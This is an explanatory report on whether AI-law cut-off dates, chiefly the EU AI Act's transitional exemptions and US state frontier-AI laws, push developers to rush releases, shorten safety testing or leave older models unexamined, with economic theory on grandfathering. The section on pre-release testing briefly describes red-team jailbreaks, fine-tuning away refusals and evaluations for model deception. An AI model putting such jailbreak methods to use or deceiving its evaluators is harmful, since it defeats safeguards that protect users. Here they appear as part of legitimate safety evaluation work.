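# Do regulatory deadlines cut short AI safety testing and change when models are released?

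## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) take effect on dates that legislators set in advance. Several are more lenient toward models and systems already on sale by such a date than toward those that arrive later. The main example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which phases in its duties over several years. Some politicians and campaigners argue that such dates lead developers to rush releases, cut safety testing short, or leave older models unexamined. It is hard to establish whether they do, because AI companies have many other reasons to hurry.

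Suppose two companies train identical large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. One starts supplying its model in the EU on 1 August 2025 and the other on 2 August. Under the EU AI Act's transitional rules, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, the first company has until 2 August 2027 to meet the duties for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks. The second must meet them from the start, even though its model poses the same risks. For the most powerful models, the European Commission's list of duties includes reducing serious risks, reporting incidents, maintaining cybersecurity and evaluating the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave).

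### The legal terms

The application date is the day a legal duty begins to bind, which was 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models. The AI Act had formally entered into force a year earlier, on 1 August 2024. The enforcement date is the day the regulator may begin to investigate and fine. For general-purpose models it fell on 2 August 2026, so a company could be in breach for a year without risking a fine, as the law firm CMS noted in *EU’s AI Act published in Official Journal, transition periods now known* (2024). The Commission also promised some patience during that year with companies that had signed its code of practice but could not yet follow all of it.

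The cut-off date separates products that the law treats as existing from those it treats as new. In the example it is also the application date, though legislators can choose different dates for the two. EU law classifies a model or system by when it was placed on the market, meaning first supplied commercially in the Union, whether for money or free of charge. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "release". The Commission regards all versions that one developer derives from the same large training run as a single model, so a renamed version launched in 2026 can still be a legacy model, meaning one first supplied before the cut-off date. A company hoping for lenient treatment therefore only needs to supply the first version before that date.

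Grandfathering means exempting products that were on the market before the cut-off date, either temporarily or permanently. The AI Act gives such general-purpose models a two-year exemption. High-risk systems, which are AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring or in the safety parts of regulated products, stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. Only those used by public authorities have a fixed deadline. CMS would reserve the term "grandfathering" for the open-ended exemption and call the two-year version a postponed deadline.

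The transition period is the time that existing products get to comply. Usage varies here too. The European Commission's *What to consider when legislation has been revised*, a page on energy-efficient products, uses the phrase for the lead time before a new regulation applies, when manufacturers may still sell products that meet the old standard. American rules have their own terms. eCFR's *§ 248.18 Effective date; transition rule*, part of a privacy rule for securities firms in the government's online code of regulations, became effective on 13 November 2000, set a "compliance date" of 1 July 2001 to give firms time to build the necessary systems, and grandfathered service agreements for two years.

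A cliff effect is a large change in legal burden that follows from a small difference in timing. Tax economists use a near-equivalent term, "time notch". *Working today vs. working tomorrow*, a study of labour supply, uses it for a jump in tax liability at a cut-off date, which gives people a reason to shift work to just before that date. The size of the cliff effect for an AI developer depends on what the company would have done anyway. If it already runs every test the law demands and writes up the results, it gains little from the two extra years.

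### Rush, compression and neglect

The worry about deadlines contains three claims. The first, rush, is that developers release models earlier than they otherwise would. The second, compression, is that they test for less time or less thoroughly. The third, neglect, is that they leave older models untested because the law does not yet apply to them, or never will.

Most public criticism has been about companies rushing releases. When the EU moved to delay its rules for high-risk systems, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, told Tech Policy Press that the timeline created "an incentive to put things on the market" early, especially riskier systems, because those carry the most obligations. Vranken, of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, expected that some companies might release risky systems before late 2027 to avoid the costs of compliance. The law firm Simmons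 & Simmons had already noted the same advantage in the rules for general-purpose models, describing the exemption for models on the market before 2 August 2025 as partial relief for developers who faced unclear duties. These statements, all made in advance, show that people in the field saw an incentive to release before the deadlines, but they don't show whether any company acted on it.

A company can rush a release without compressing its testing. For example, it may finish testing a model in June but hold it for a product launch in September. Moving that launch to July to beat a cut-off date would not shorten testing. The company could also release sooner by hiring more testers or leaving out a feature that was running late.

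Compression can also happen without rush. If training overruns and the launch date doesn't change, testers have less time. A new law could reduce testing further without moving any launch, if the people who would have run the tests spend their time on legal paperwork instead.

A developer can neglect an older model without having changed its release date or cut short its testing. The model may have come out two years before the cut-off date, after careful testing by the standards of its day, and the developer may never go back to it with better methods. The law firm Hogan Lovells sees a loophole in how the AI Act treats high-risk systems. Product-safety law generally sets a later but definite deadline after which non-compliant products must leave the market, whereas the Act exempts older systems until someone changes their design significantly. That condition could discourage improvement,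 since a redesign large enough to make a system safer might also end its exemption.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Evidence of rush should appear in launch dates, evidence of compression in the length and depth of testing, and evidence of neglect in what developers do or fail to do about models already in use. The three problems also need separate remedies, because a longer testing period for new models does nothing for a model that millions of people already use.

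### Duties, catch-up dates and review clocks

A deadline can apply to the developer of a new product, the developer of an old one, or the regulator, and its effects differ in each case.

The start date of a new duty leads developers to launch earlier if products already on the market are exempt. If the duty applies to old and new products from the same day, a developer gains almost nothing by launching the day before, and one that is not ready may prefer to wait or stay out of that market. A deadline for existing products to comply gives developers no reason to launch early. They must either test and document an ageing model or withdraw it, and withdrawal may cost less if few customers still use the model.

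A review clock limits the time a regulator has to decide on a product. The regulator, rather than the developer, is then at risk of rushing, and the product comes out later than it would without a review. A minimum review period guarantees reviewers a set amount of time, and the product can't be released until the period ends.

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive them. This is only a partial example of a review clock, because the government has no decision to make, and the order rules out using the scheme to create compulsory licensing. The scheme can still delay a launch. The law firm Fenwick noted that public release usually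 follows the partner phase, so the practical delay may exceed 30 days. Another firm, Skadden, advised developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) to consider whether to build the period into their release timelines. Reviewers get at most 30 days, which PBS reported was less than some in the industry had expected. It is hard to judge from outside how the scheme works in practice, because the government finalised it in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

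Governments can also slow a launch when no statutory deadline applies. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer.

### What pre-release testing consists of

Before releasing their most capable models, developers check for abilities that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks, and for signs that the model could cause harm acting on its own. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the common methods and roughly how long each takes.

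The quickest method is to compare the new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) than a model the developer has already released as safe enough, the developer infers that it adds little risk. Most of this testing is automated, and it takes days. In a "bottleneck assessment", testers examine whether the model supplies a skill that attackers need but now lack, such as laboratory technique for a novice. The assessment combines automated tests, manual tests and expert review, and takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something worrying turns up. The most realistic method is a simulation in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for part of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare success rates. The Forum calls such studies extremely resource-intensive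 and suggests that they may work best as periodic checks, separate from any particular release.

Another report in the Frontier Model Forum's series explains that if a model crosses a danger threshold, its developer adds safeguards and then has to test them. Testers act as attackers, rewording forbidden requests until the model complies (a "jailbreak") or retraining it on a few examples to remove its refusals. This work cannot finish until the safeguards exist, so it tends to fall just before launch, when a fixed date puts the most pressure on testing.

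Outside groups repeat or extend some of the work. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave them early versions of the model to test for capabilities including deception, long stretches of independent work and cyberattacks. Developers usually publish the results in a document called a system card. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, before release, companies that sign the EU's code of practice must also send the regulator a safety report covering the risks they identified, the measures they took and any outside evaluations.

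A company can shorten some of this by paying for enough computers to run thousands of benchmark questions in parallel. It has less power to speed up designing and debugging a new test, running a trial with human volunteers or having an expert interpret the results. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says that testing teams need time to design or adapt their evaluations, debug them, run them and analyse the results, and gives at least 20 business days as appropriate in most cases. Outside testers often get less. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's compilation from company documents, reports that a British government institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

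The number of days spent testing is only a rough measure of thoroughness, however. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that deeper access can partly make up for a short testing window. For instance, a tester who can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs needs fewer samples to reach a statistically significant result. With poor access, testers may accomplish little even in a long window. Developers can also start testing on an unfinished version, at the risk that the model changes before launch, or continue testing during a limited release. Either approach can bring the launch forward without reducing the total hours of testing, although the second moves some of those hours to after people have begun using the model.

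Neglecting old models can weaken the testing of new ones, because new models are often assessed by comparison with old ones. Under the code, a company may use a model that was on the market before the code's publication as a "safe reference model", even if that model never went through the code's full assessment. The company must know the older model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. It can then skip independent outside evaluation of a new model that scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks and shows no other sign of materially greater risk. The benchmark condition limits this exemption to models that are no more capable than their predecessors in dangerous areas, but for those models, any gap in the older model's testing carries over to the new one.

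### Competition as a rival explanation

Competition also sets release dates and testing time, and would do so without any AI law. Some testers said in July 2026 that they now had days where they once had weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The article gives two reasons, neither of which involves a legal deadline. American companies are racing to bring out new models. Testers also have little power to demand more time, according to Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, because companies let them in voluntarily and testers have to stay on good terms with them.

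Competition also shapes the deadlines. In May 2026, President Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of the American order, saying he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China, PBS reported. If a government keeps a review short because it fears falling behind a rival, competition is partly responsible for whatever the review misses.

The two explanations imply different launch patterns. Companies racing one another should launch close to their rivals' launches, at any time of year and in every large market. A legal cut-off date should produce bunching, which means more launches just before the date than one would otherwise expect, probably followed by a lull. The bunching should appear only among the products and in the places that the law covers. If deadlines compress testing, testing periods should be shorter just before the date than in other months. But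 both forces can act on the same launch. A company three weeks from finishing a model might bring the launch forward to beat the law, and a rival's announcement that month would be another reason to do so. Few companies make models of this size, and each launches only a few a year, so a launch in the last week of July 2025 fits either explanation.

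## What the AI laws exempt, and from which dates

A developer's incentive to launch before a legal cut-off date depends on how much more the law would require of the same product if it launched just after. In the European Union and the American states with laws on advanced AI, the difference ranges from almost nothing to a permanent exemption from most duties. It is largest for the EU's high-risk systems. In July 2026, EU legislators postponed the cut-off date for these systems, publishing the change nine days before the original date.

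### General-purpose models

The cut-off date for general-purpose models, 2 August 2025, has passed. Developers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to meet the Act's duties. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the same two dates apply to the duty to publish a summary of the model's training content.

Launching a model one day before the cutoff gave its developer two extra years to comply but only one extra year without the risk of fines, because the Commission could not fine anyone over these duties until 2 August 2026. Since then, the developer of a newer model has risked a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the trade publication PPC Land reported. The developer of a legacy model does not face that risk until August 2027. Simmons & Simmons warned that private parties could sue over non-compliant modified models from 2 August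 2025, a year before fines could begin, and the same reasoning applies to new models generally.

The developer of a legacy model may also have less to do when its deadline arrives. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, the developer need not retrain the model, or make it "unlearn" material, where that isn't feasible. It must disclose and justify any gaps in the required information. For example, a company that trained a model in 2023 and kept no record of some of the web pages it used can't reconstruct the list, so it would publish an incomplete summary and explain what is missing. This leniency affects paperwork more than safety testing, because testers need access to the model rather than to its training records.

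An early launch also covers the developer's own later versions from the same training run. If a different company modifies the model, the rule of thumb in the Commission's guidelines is that it becomes the provider of a new model when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

A few weeks before the guidelines came out, Simmons & Simmons argued for a more generous rule, under which every modified version of a legacy model would share the exemption, even if it was released after the cut-off date. Its best argument was that a company cannot usefully document its changes to a model whose original developer has not yet had to document anything. The one-third threshold removes most of that problem. For example, a retailer that adapts a language model for its customer-service chatbot uses a tiny fraction of the original computing power, so it doesn't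 become the provider of a new model.

The exemption was always likely to lose its value quickly for leading developers, because they periodically train new models from scratch, and each of these is subject to the full duties from its first day on sale. A developer that rushed out a model in July 2025 gained some time for that model and any models derived from it, but not for the next model it trained from scratch.

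### Which date counts for high-risk systems

The AI Act divides high-risk systems into two groups. Stand-alone systems, listed in Annex III, do sensitive work such as ranking job applicants or scoring credit. Embedded systems are AI safety parts in products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and toys, which already have their own EU safety rules. The Act originally set one cut-off date, 2 August 2026, for both groups. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties themselves to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded ones.

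For months it was unclear whether the cut-off date for exempting older systems would move along with the application dates. When negotiators announced their deal in May 2026, they gave only the new application dates. Simmons & Simmons' *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act* (2026) listed the cut-off date among the points that nobody could settle without the full text. Later that month, Tech Jack Solutions' *The EU AI Act Window That Falls Through the Cracks* (2026), a planning guide for companies entering the EU market, advised those that could launch before 2 August to "accelerate". The guide credits part of its analysis to the law firm Gibson Dunn, but Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026) does not discuss the cut-off date. The guide is a poor authority on the law, but it is a written example of advice to hurry because of a cut-off date.

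The final text moved the exemption's cut-off along with the start of the high-risk duties. Under Article 111(2), the exemption covers high-risk systems first supplied "before the date of application of Chapter III referred to in Article 113", as shown in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which copies the EU's consolidated version of the Act. Chapter III contains the high-risk duties, which now begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 under Article 113, so those are also the cut-off dates. *Digital Omnibus AI*, from the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, reaches the same conclusion for both groups of systems, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reaches it for stand-alone systems.

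The drafting leaves some room for confusion about the exemption's cut-off date. Other parts of Chapter III, on the bodies that certify products, have applied since August 2025, so the chapter has no single date of application. The preamble to the original Act still ties the exemption to the "general date of application", which remains 2 August 2026. But a preamble cannot override an article, and the amending regulation's own preamble refers to systems on the market before "the relevant provisions" apply. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the new application dates but contradicts the new text by giving 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older high-risk systems. A developer relying on that page would think it had already missed an exemption that is open until December 2027 or August 2028.

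The amendment also removed a gap that had discouraged last-minute launches of embedded systems. Under the original Act, the duties for these systems began on 2 August 2027, a year after the exemption's cut-off date. A manufacturer that first sold an AI-equipped medical device in July 2027 would therefore have had to comply that August. Now the exemption stays open until the duties start, so a system launched the day before still qualifies.

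The exemption can also cover units sold after the cut-off date. EU product law normally applies the placing-on-the-market test to each unit, so a factory can't keep selling an old design just because it sold the first unit in time. Recital 39, in the preamble to the EU's amending regulation, treats high-risk AI differently. If a company lawfully supplied one unit before the cut-off date, it may keep selling units of the same type and model without new duties or certification, as long as the design stays the same. A developer therefore needs only one genuine sale before the date to protect all its later sales of that design.

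The protection has no end date if the customers are private companies. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. Launching a day before the cut-off gives them an extra two years and eight months to comply for a stand-alone system, and two years for an embedded one. Under a separate rule, AI in the EU's large shared databases, such as the one for visas, has until 31 December 2030 to comply if it enters service before 2 August 2027.

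### A hiring system on either side of the date

Suppose two companies sell identical software that ranks job applicants. One supplies its first private employer on 1 December 2027, and the other does so on 2 December. The table compares their duties, based on the Commission's list and Data Protection Report (2026), a data law blog.

| Duty | First supplied on 1 December 2027 | First supplied on 2 December 2027 |
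| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer runs a risk management system | Only after a significant design change | Yes |
| Developer checks the quality of its data | Only after a significant design change | Yes |
| Developer builds in logging and human oversight | Only after a significant design change | Yes |
| Developer writes technical documentation, then assesses and declares conformity | Only after a significant design change | Yes, before the first sale |
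| Developer registers the system and gives employers instructions | Only after a significant design change | Yes |
| Employer provides competent human oversight | Only after a significant design change | Yes |
| Employer informs applicants, and informs or consults workers | Only after a significant design change | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Neither uses AI to detect employees' emotions at work, outside medical and safety uses | Yes | Yes |
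| Both follow data-protection and discrimination law | Yes | Yes |

Article 111 exempts "operators", a term that covers both developers and employers, so the employer is exempt along with the developer. An employer that buys the earlier system in 2030, more than two years after the rules take effect, would still have no high-risk duties under the Act. It would still have duties under other laws. Data Protection Report describes the Act's rules for employers as an extension of existing data-protection and employment law, so the exemption relieves an employer of less than it does a developer.

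A developer that has tested for bias, kept records and designed the software so that a recruiter can overrule it mostly avoids paperwork and certification by selling early. A developer that has done none of this avoids far more work. As Data Protection Report explains, the duties apply during development and are harder to meet after launch. The least prepared developer therefore has the strongest reason to make one sale before the date, although a safety rule should encourage the opposite.

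Weak enforcement would reduce every company's incentive to rush a release to get an exemption. A company that expects no inspection for years could launch after the cutoff date and ignore the duties, though it would be breaking the law. EU countries had until 2 August 2026 to appoint the authorities that enforce these rules, and Data Protection Report said that most were not on track.

Much also depends on what counts as a significant design change. The Act's original preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, equates it with a "substantial modification". The Act defines that as a change that the developer did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Legacy systems never had such an assessment, so there is no official baseline for comparison. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act* interprets a significant design change as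 an unplanned change to a system's logic, algorithms or key design decisions, and points out that a regulator could also use the vagueness to justify a strict interpretation.

The hiring software would clearly keep its exemption after a change of colour scheme, but would probably lose it if the company replaced the language model inside and the new model ranked applicants differently. Many companies build on models from other developers, which sometimes withdraw old versions. A company that loses access to its model may have to make a change that ends its exemption. A system that runs on the company's own software could stay unchanged for much longer.

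### Generated content and outright bans

Article 50(2) requires developers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for those on the market before August. An early launch therefore delayed the duty by only four months, and an image generator launched in July 2026 now has the same marking duty as one launched in September.

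The amendment also suggests that, since 2 August 2026, developers of older chatbots have had to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Hogan Lovells had raised a question about the original Act, which had no rule for older systems with transparency duties alone, such as chatbots. Some lawyers might have read that gap as an exemption for every chatbot already in use. But the new four-month extension for the marking duty only makes sense if that duty would otherwise have applied to older systems straight away. The same reasoning would apply to the chatbot duty.

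The Act's bans apply to AI systems regardless of when they launched. A ban on systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. The law firm Cooley notes that it has no exemption for systems already on the market. Developers of general image tools must have reasonable safeguards against such use. Because the ban covers continued use as well as new sales, developers have a reason to revisit their older systems.

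### The loophole argument and the reply

Critics of the high-risk exemption object mainly to its permanence. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Sergey Lagodinsky calling it "a loophole" and "a weak spot" in the law. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gave the example of hiring software, which could stay outside the Act indefinitely if it was launched before 2 December 2027 and not substantially altered. Bram Vranken predicted that a large part of the high-risk systems launched before December 2027 would never have to comply. All three spoke in April 2026, before the final text, and the amendment left the exemption permanent.

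Their argument holds even if no company rushes. Under the original Act, the developer of a stand-alone system launched in early 2027 would have had to comply from the start. Now the same system is permanently exempt if it serves private customers and keeps its design. The postponement added 16 months' worth of ordinary launches to the exempt group, which made neglect of older systems more likely whether or not it changed launch dates. Estimating how much more likely would require knowing how many such systems companies launch and how long they leave them unchanged.

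Defenders of the exemption appeal to legal certainty. The original preamble also gives this reason, along with giving companies time to adapt and avoiding disruption to the market, including for people who already use the systems. A company that designed its product under the old rules can fairly complain if the law later makes that product illegal. The complaint is weaker for a system designed after the Act was published in 2024, because its developer could read most of the coming duties before starting work.

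Another reason legislators delayed the duties was that the technical standards were late. These standards turn general duties, such as having adequate human oversight, into specific steps that a company can follow and an assessor can check. Cooley explains that without the delay, companies would have had to demonstrate compliance before the standards were final. The amending regulation cites both the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. The Commission first proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards, but legislators chose fixed dates.

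Missing standards are a good reason to start the duties later, but not a reason for a system sold in November 2027 to still be exempt in 2032, when companies should have had the standards for years. Legal certainty doesn't require a permanent exemption either, because a fixed deadline several years away would also provide it. The same article sets such deadlines for general-purpose models and for public authorities. In its critique of the original Act, Hogan Lovells compared high-risk systems with general-purpose models and found the official reasons for treating high-risk systems differently "not entirely convincing".

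The cost of redoing finished products is the best argument for a permanent exemption. A developer may have to rebuild an old system to add logging, or search for data records it never kept. If the product has few customers left, withdrawing it may be cheaper, and those customers would lose a tool they rely on. For some systems, no deadline would be long enough to make the work worthwhile. But this argument supports an exemption for hardship cases better than a blanket exemption, which would also cover new, widely used products whose developers could have prepared.

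Hogan Lovells suggests that even without a change to the law, fast technical progress could push older systems out of the market or force redesigns that bring them under the Act. But it notes that companies build most of these systems for narrow purposes and may not need to change the design significantly, even as methods improve.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws give developers much less reason to rush, because most of the duties they impose fall on the company as a whole. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish, follow and annually review a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its frontier models. The statute has no separate transition period for models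 released before 2026, so a company could not avoid these duties by launching in December 2025.

Two other Californian duties apply to models already in use, regardless of their age. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

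California attaches one duty to each launch. By the time a developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, it must publish a transparency report describing the model and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. A company that launched a model on 31 December 2025, the day before the duty began, did not have to publish this report until it substantially modified the model. Leading developers were already publishing much of this information in system cards, so launching a day earlier made little difference to them. The law also leaves the choice of tests largely to the company's own framework, so an early launch mainly avoided the report rather than testing.

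New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York has already replaced much of the law's original text with language modelled on California's, including a requirement for a report at each launch. A developer that moved a launch from January to 31 December 2026 would avoid the New York report but gain almost nothing, because it would still have to produce a similar one for California.

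Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Launching a model before the law takes effect doesn't exempt a company from these audits. In all three states, company size matters more than launch date, because the heaviest duties apply only to developers above the revenue threshold, however early they released their models.

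SB 53 imposes a company-wide duty on large developers to follow their own frameworks, but sets no deadline for retesting models released before 2026. If a developer's framework calls for testing only before a new release, the developer can comply with the law without retesting its older models.

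## Economic theory of acting before a rule takes effect

Economists studied laws that favour existing products over new ones long before AI laws of this kind existed. Most of their work concerns cars, power plants and taxes. Some of it explains why such laws keep old products in use, which is relevant to the neglect of older AI models. Other papers explain why firms act early to qualify for lenient treatment, which is relevant to rushed releases. None of these papers covers pre-launch safety testing, but a simple model can connect early release to lost testing time.

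### Why old products stay in use

Howard Gruenspecht described the basic mechanism in *Differentiated Regulation* (1982), an article on emission standards for cars. Stricter standards make new cars more expensive, so some buyers turn to used cars and push up their prices. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) explains that an owner scraps a car when the repair it needs costs more than the car's value in working order minus its scrap value. For example, suppose a car is worth $3,000 in working order and $500 as scrap, and needs a $2,600 repair. The repair would add only $2,500, so the owner scraps the car. If the new standards raise the car's value in working order to $3,200, the repair would add $2,700, so the owner repairs it and the older, more polluting car stays on the road.

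Total pollution can therefore rise for a time after the law becomes stricter, as Gruenspecht calculated for carbon monoxide under the American standards of 1981. Economists now call this the Gruenspecht effect, as in Jacobsen and van Benthem's *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*.

Stavins extends the reasoning to any equipment that wears out. In his model, competing firms run identical machines whose maintenance costs rise with age. A firm buys a new machine if its lifetime earnings will cover its price, and retires an old one when maintaining it costs as much as it earns. A rule that applies only to new machines raises their price. Firms then buy fewer until earnings per machine rise enough to cover the higher price, and those higher earnings also make it profitable to run old machines longer. Stavins expects the most harm where equipment lasts a long time and newer versions are much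 cleaner.

Leading AI models fit the first condition poorly because developers replace them quickly, which leaves little service life to extend. Hiring software and the AI in medical devices can stay in use for much longer. The second condition is harder to judge. Newer cars usually pollute less than older ones, but a newer AI model may have better safeguards and also be more useful to someone planning a cyberattack. If the newest models are the most dangerous, a rule that delays them could reduce total risk even though it keeps older models in use.

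The lawyer Peter Huber's criticism of American risk regulation depends on a similar assumption about new products. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, observes that agencies usually "screen" new risks but only "set standards" for old ones. Screening requires a firm to prove that its product is acceptable before it gets permission to sell it, while standard setting lets the firm carry on as before until the agency proves that there is a problem. The Food and Drug Administration can refuse a new food additive because nobody has shown it to be safe. But when the workplace safety agency tried to tighten its limit on benzene, the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the agency first had to demonstrate a significant risk.

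Delay also hurts a firm waiting for permission, which loses sales while its patent runs down, but helps a firm waiting for a standard, which saves the cost of complying with it. Huber thinks Congress accepts this imbalance because cleaning up old risks requires visible spending, while few people notice when a new product never arrives.

He objects that most new products replace older ones and so don't simply add to the total risk. *Redistributing Risk* (1985), an article in the magazine *Regulation* that quotes him on this point, gives the example of new power plants. Firms build these to stricter standards, and usually on more remote sites, than the old plants whose output the new ones replace. This argument is weaker for an AI model that can do dangerous things no earlier product could.

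The EU regulates high-risk AI less strictly than Huber's screening would, since most developers assess their own systems and need no licence. It is also more lenient towards old products than his standard setting, because its exemption for high-risk systems with private customers has no end date, while an agency that sets standards can eventually regulate an old product.

Stavins also offers a political explanation for such rules. Established firms may welcome strict duties for newcomers because those duties make it more expensive to compete with established firms. Legislators can place the cost on unbuilt factories, which have no workers or owners to complain.

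### The dispute over exempting existing products

Two Harvard economists of law have given different answers to whether governments should protect firms from changes in the law. Louis Kaplow mostly opposes such protection. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argued that uncertainty about government action is in many ways like any other uncertainty that businesses face. In a later restatement, *Transition Policy*, Kaplow (2003) compares legal change to flooding. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much on flood plains, because they keep the profits in dry years while taxpayers cover the flood losses. In the same way, a manufacturer that suspects its product is harmful will make more of it if it expects a future ban to exempt existing producers.

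To simplify the analysis, Kaplow assumes that the new law is a good one and that firms know in advance how it will treat existing products, but doesn't claim that these assumptions are realistic. If the law is a mistake, exempting existing products limits the damage. Someone who thinks the AI Act's duties are wasteful could therefore accept Kaplow's reasoning and still favour exempting as many systems as possible.

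Kaplow also considers laws that, like the AI Act, announce a future start date and exempt whatever exists by then. He notes that firms may speed up new investments to qualify. Partly for this reason, if both options give existing firms the same relief, he prefers to exempt only investments made before the law passed rather than delay the start. Under that exemption, firms have no reason to hurry once the law has passed, because it is already too late to qualify.

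In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008), Steven Shavell defends some exemptions because a firm that replaces an old safety measure gets only part of the benefit that the new one would bring to a firm with none. In his example, a firm has a device that keeps the risk of a $700,000 accident at 7%, so its expected harm is $49,000. A better device would cost $20,000 and lower the risk to 5%, or $35,000 in expected harm. Switching would bring the total cost to $55,000, so society does better if the firm keeps the old device. Switching is better if the accident would cause $900,000 of harm and a $22,000 device would reduce the risk to 4%, because the total is then $58,000, compared with $63,000 for the old device. A new firm has no old device to keep, so it should meet the current standard in both cases.

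The argument applies only to what Shavell calls durable precautions, which keep reducing risk after a firm has paid for them. Where safety depends on repeated effort, such as inspecting a tank for leaks, he finds no reason to exempt older firms, because each inspection costs them the same as it costs a newcomer.

In AI, logging and training records are durable in Shavell's sense and expensive to add to a finished system. Running a new safety evaluation on an old model is more like inspecting a tank. The cost of designing the evaluation is durable, but a developer that has built it for its latest model can often reuse it on an older one. Shavell's theory therefore supports exempting legacy models from some design and record-keeping duties much more strongly than from testing.

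The theory also gives less support to an exemption when the firm took no earlier precautions. A new precaution then brings its full benefit, and the only remaining argument for an exemption is the extra cost of adding the precaution to a finished product. Many AI systems are in this position because no AI-specific safety standard applied when developers built them.

Shavell acknowledges that the exemptions he defends may lead a firm to enter an industry earlier than it otherwise would, to gain exempt status. He concludes that governments should probably exempt fewer firms than his basic model suggests. He and Kaplow largely agree on this point, although they start from different questions. Kaplow asks how an expected exemption affects decisions made before the law changes, while Shavell mainly asks what to do with equipment that firms have already installed.

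Kaplow and Shavell disagree more about risk. Part of Kaplow's case is that firms can insure themselves against legal change or spread the risk among many shareholders. In *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, Shavell (2024) replies that such insurance is largely unavailable because a new law causes losses to many firms at once. He concludes that new standards should be somewhat milder than they would otherwise be. A milder standard could apply to old and new products alike, so this argument doesn't require a cut-off date. It is also weaker for large AI companies with many shareholders than for a small firm whose owner has invested everything in one product.

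Shavell's analysis also explains why laws often end an exemption when the owner makes a major change. A factory that has already stopped production for renovation can install new safety equipment more cheaply, so that is a sensible time to require it. But the regulator usually can't observe that cost and has to judge by the size of the renovation. Some owners will then keep their spending just low enough to keep the exemption, even if a larger renovation would be worthwhile. The AI Act's test for a significant design change gives developers a similar reason to make only small changes. Bunching could then appear in the size of updates as well as in launch dates.

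### A simple model of early release

In this illustrative model, which uses invented figures, a developer has already chosen the testing time that suits it best. More testing finds faults that would drive away customers or lead to lawsuits, but it also delays sales. At the best release date, one more day of testing is worth about as much to the developer as a day of delay costs. Releasing a day early therefore costs it very little, but each additional day cut from testing costs more than the one before because the developer gives up increasingly valuable tests.

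Let V(t) be the developer's expected profit from releasing on day t, leaving the law aside, and let t* be the best day. The slope of V is zero at t*, so the cost of releasing k days early is approximately

V(t*) − V(t* − k) ≈ ½ck²

where c measures how fast the losses grow. Now suppose that releasing before the cut-off date is worth an extra amount E. A developer that planned to release k days after the cut-off gains by moving the release forward if E is greater than ½ck². This is the same as

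k < √(2E/c)

If the exemption is worth $5 million (E) and c is $50,000 per day squared, the limit is the square root of 200, or about 14 days. Moving a release forward by a week costs the developer about $1.2 million, and moving it by 14 days costs $4.9 million, both less than the exemption is worth. If the developer had to move the release by 15 days to qualify, the cost would be $5.6 million, so it would keep its original date.

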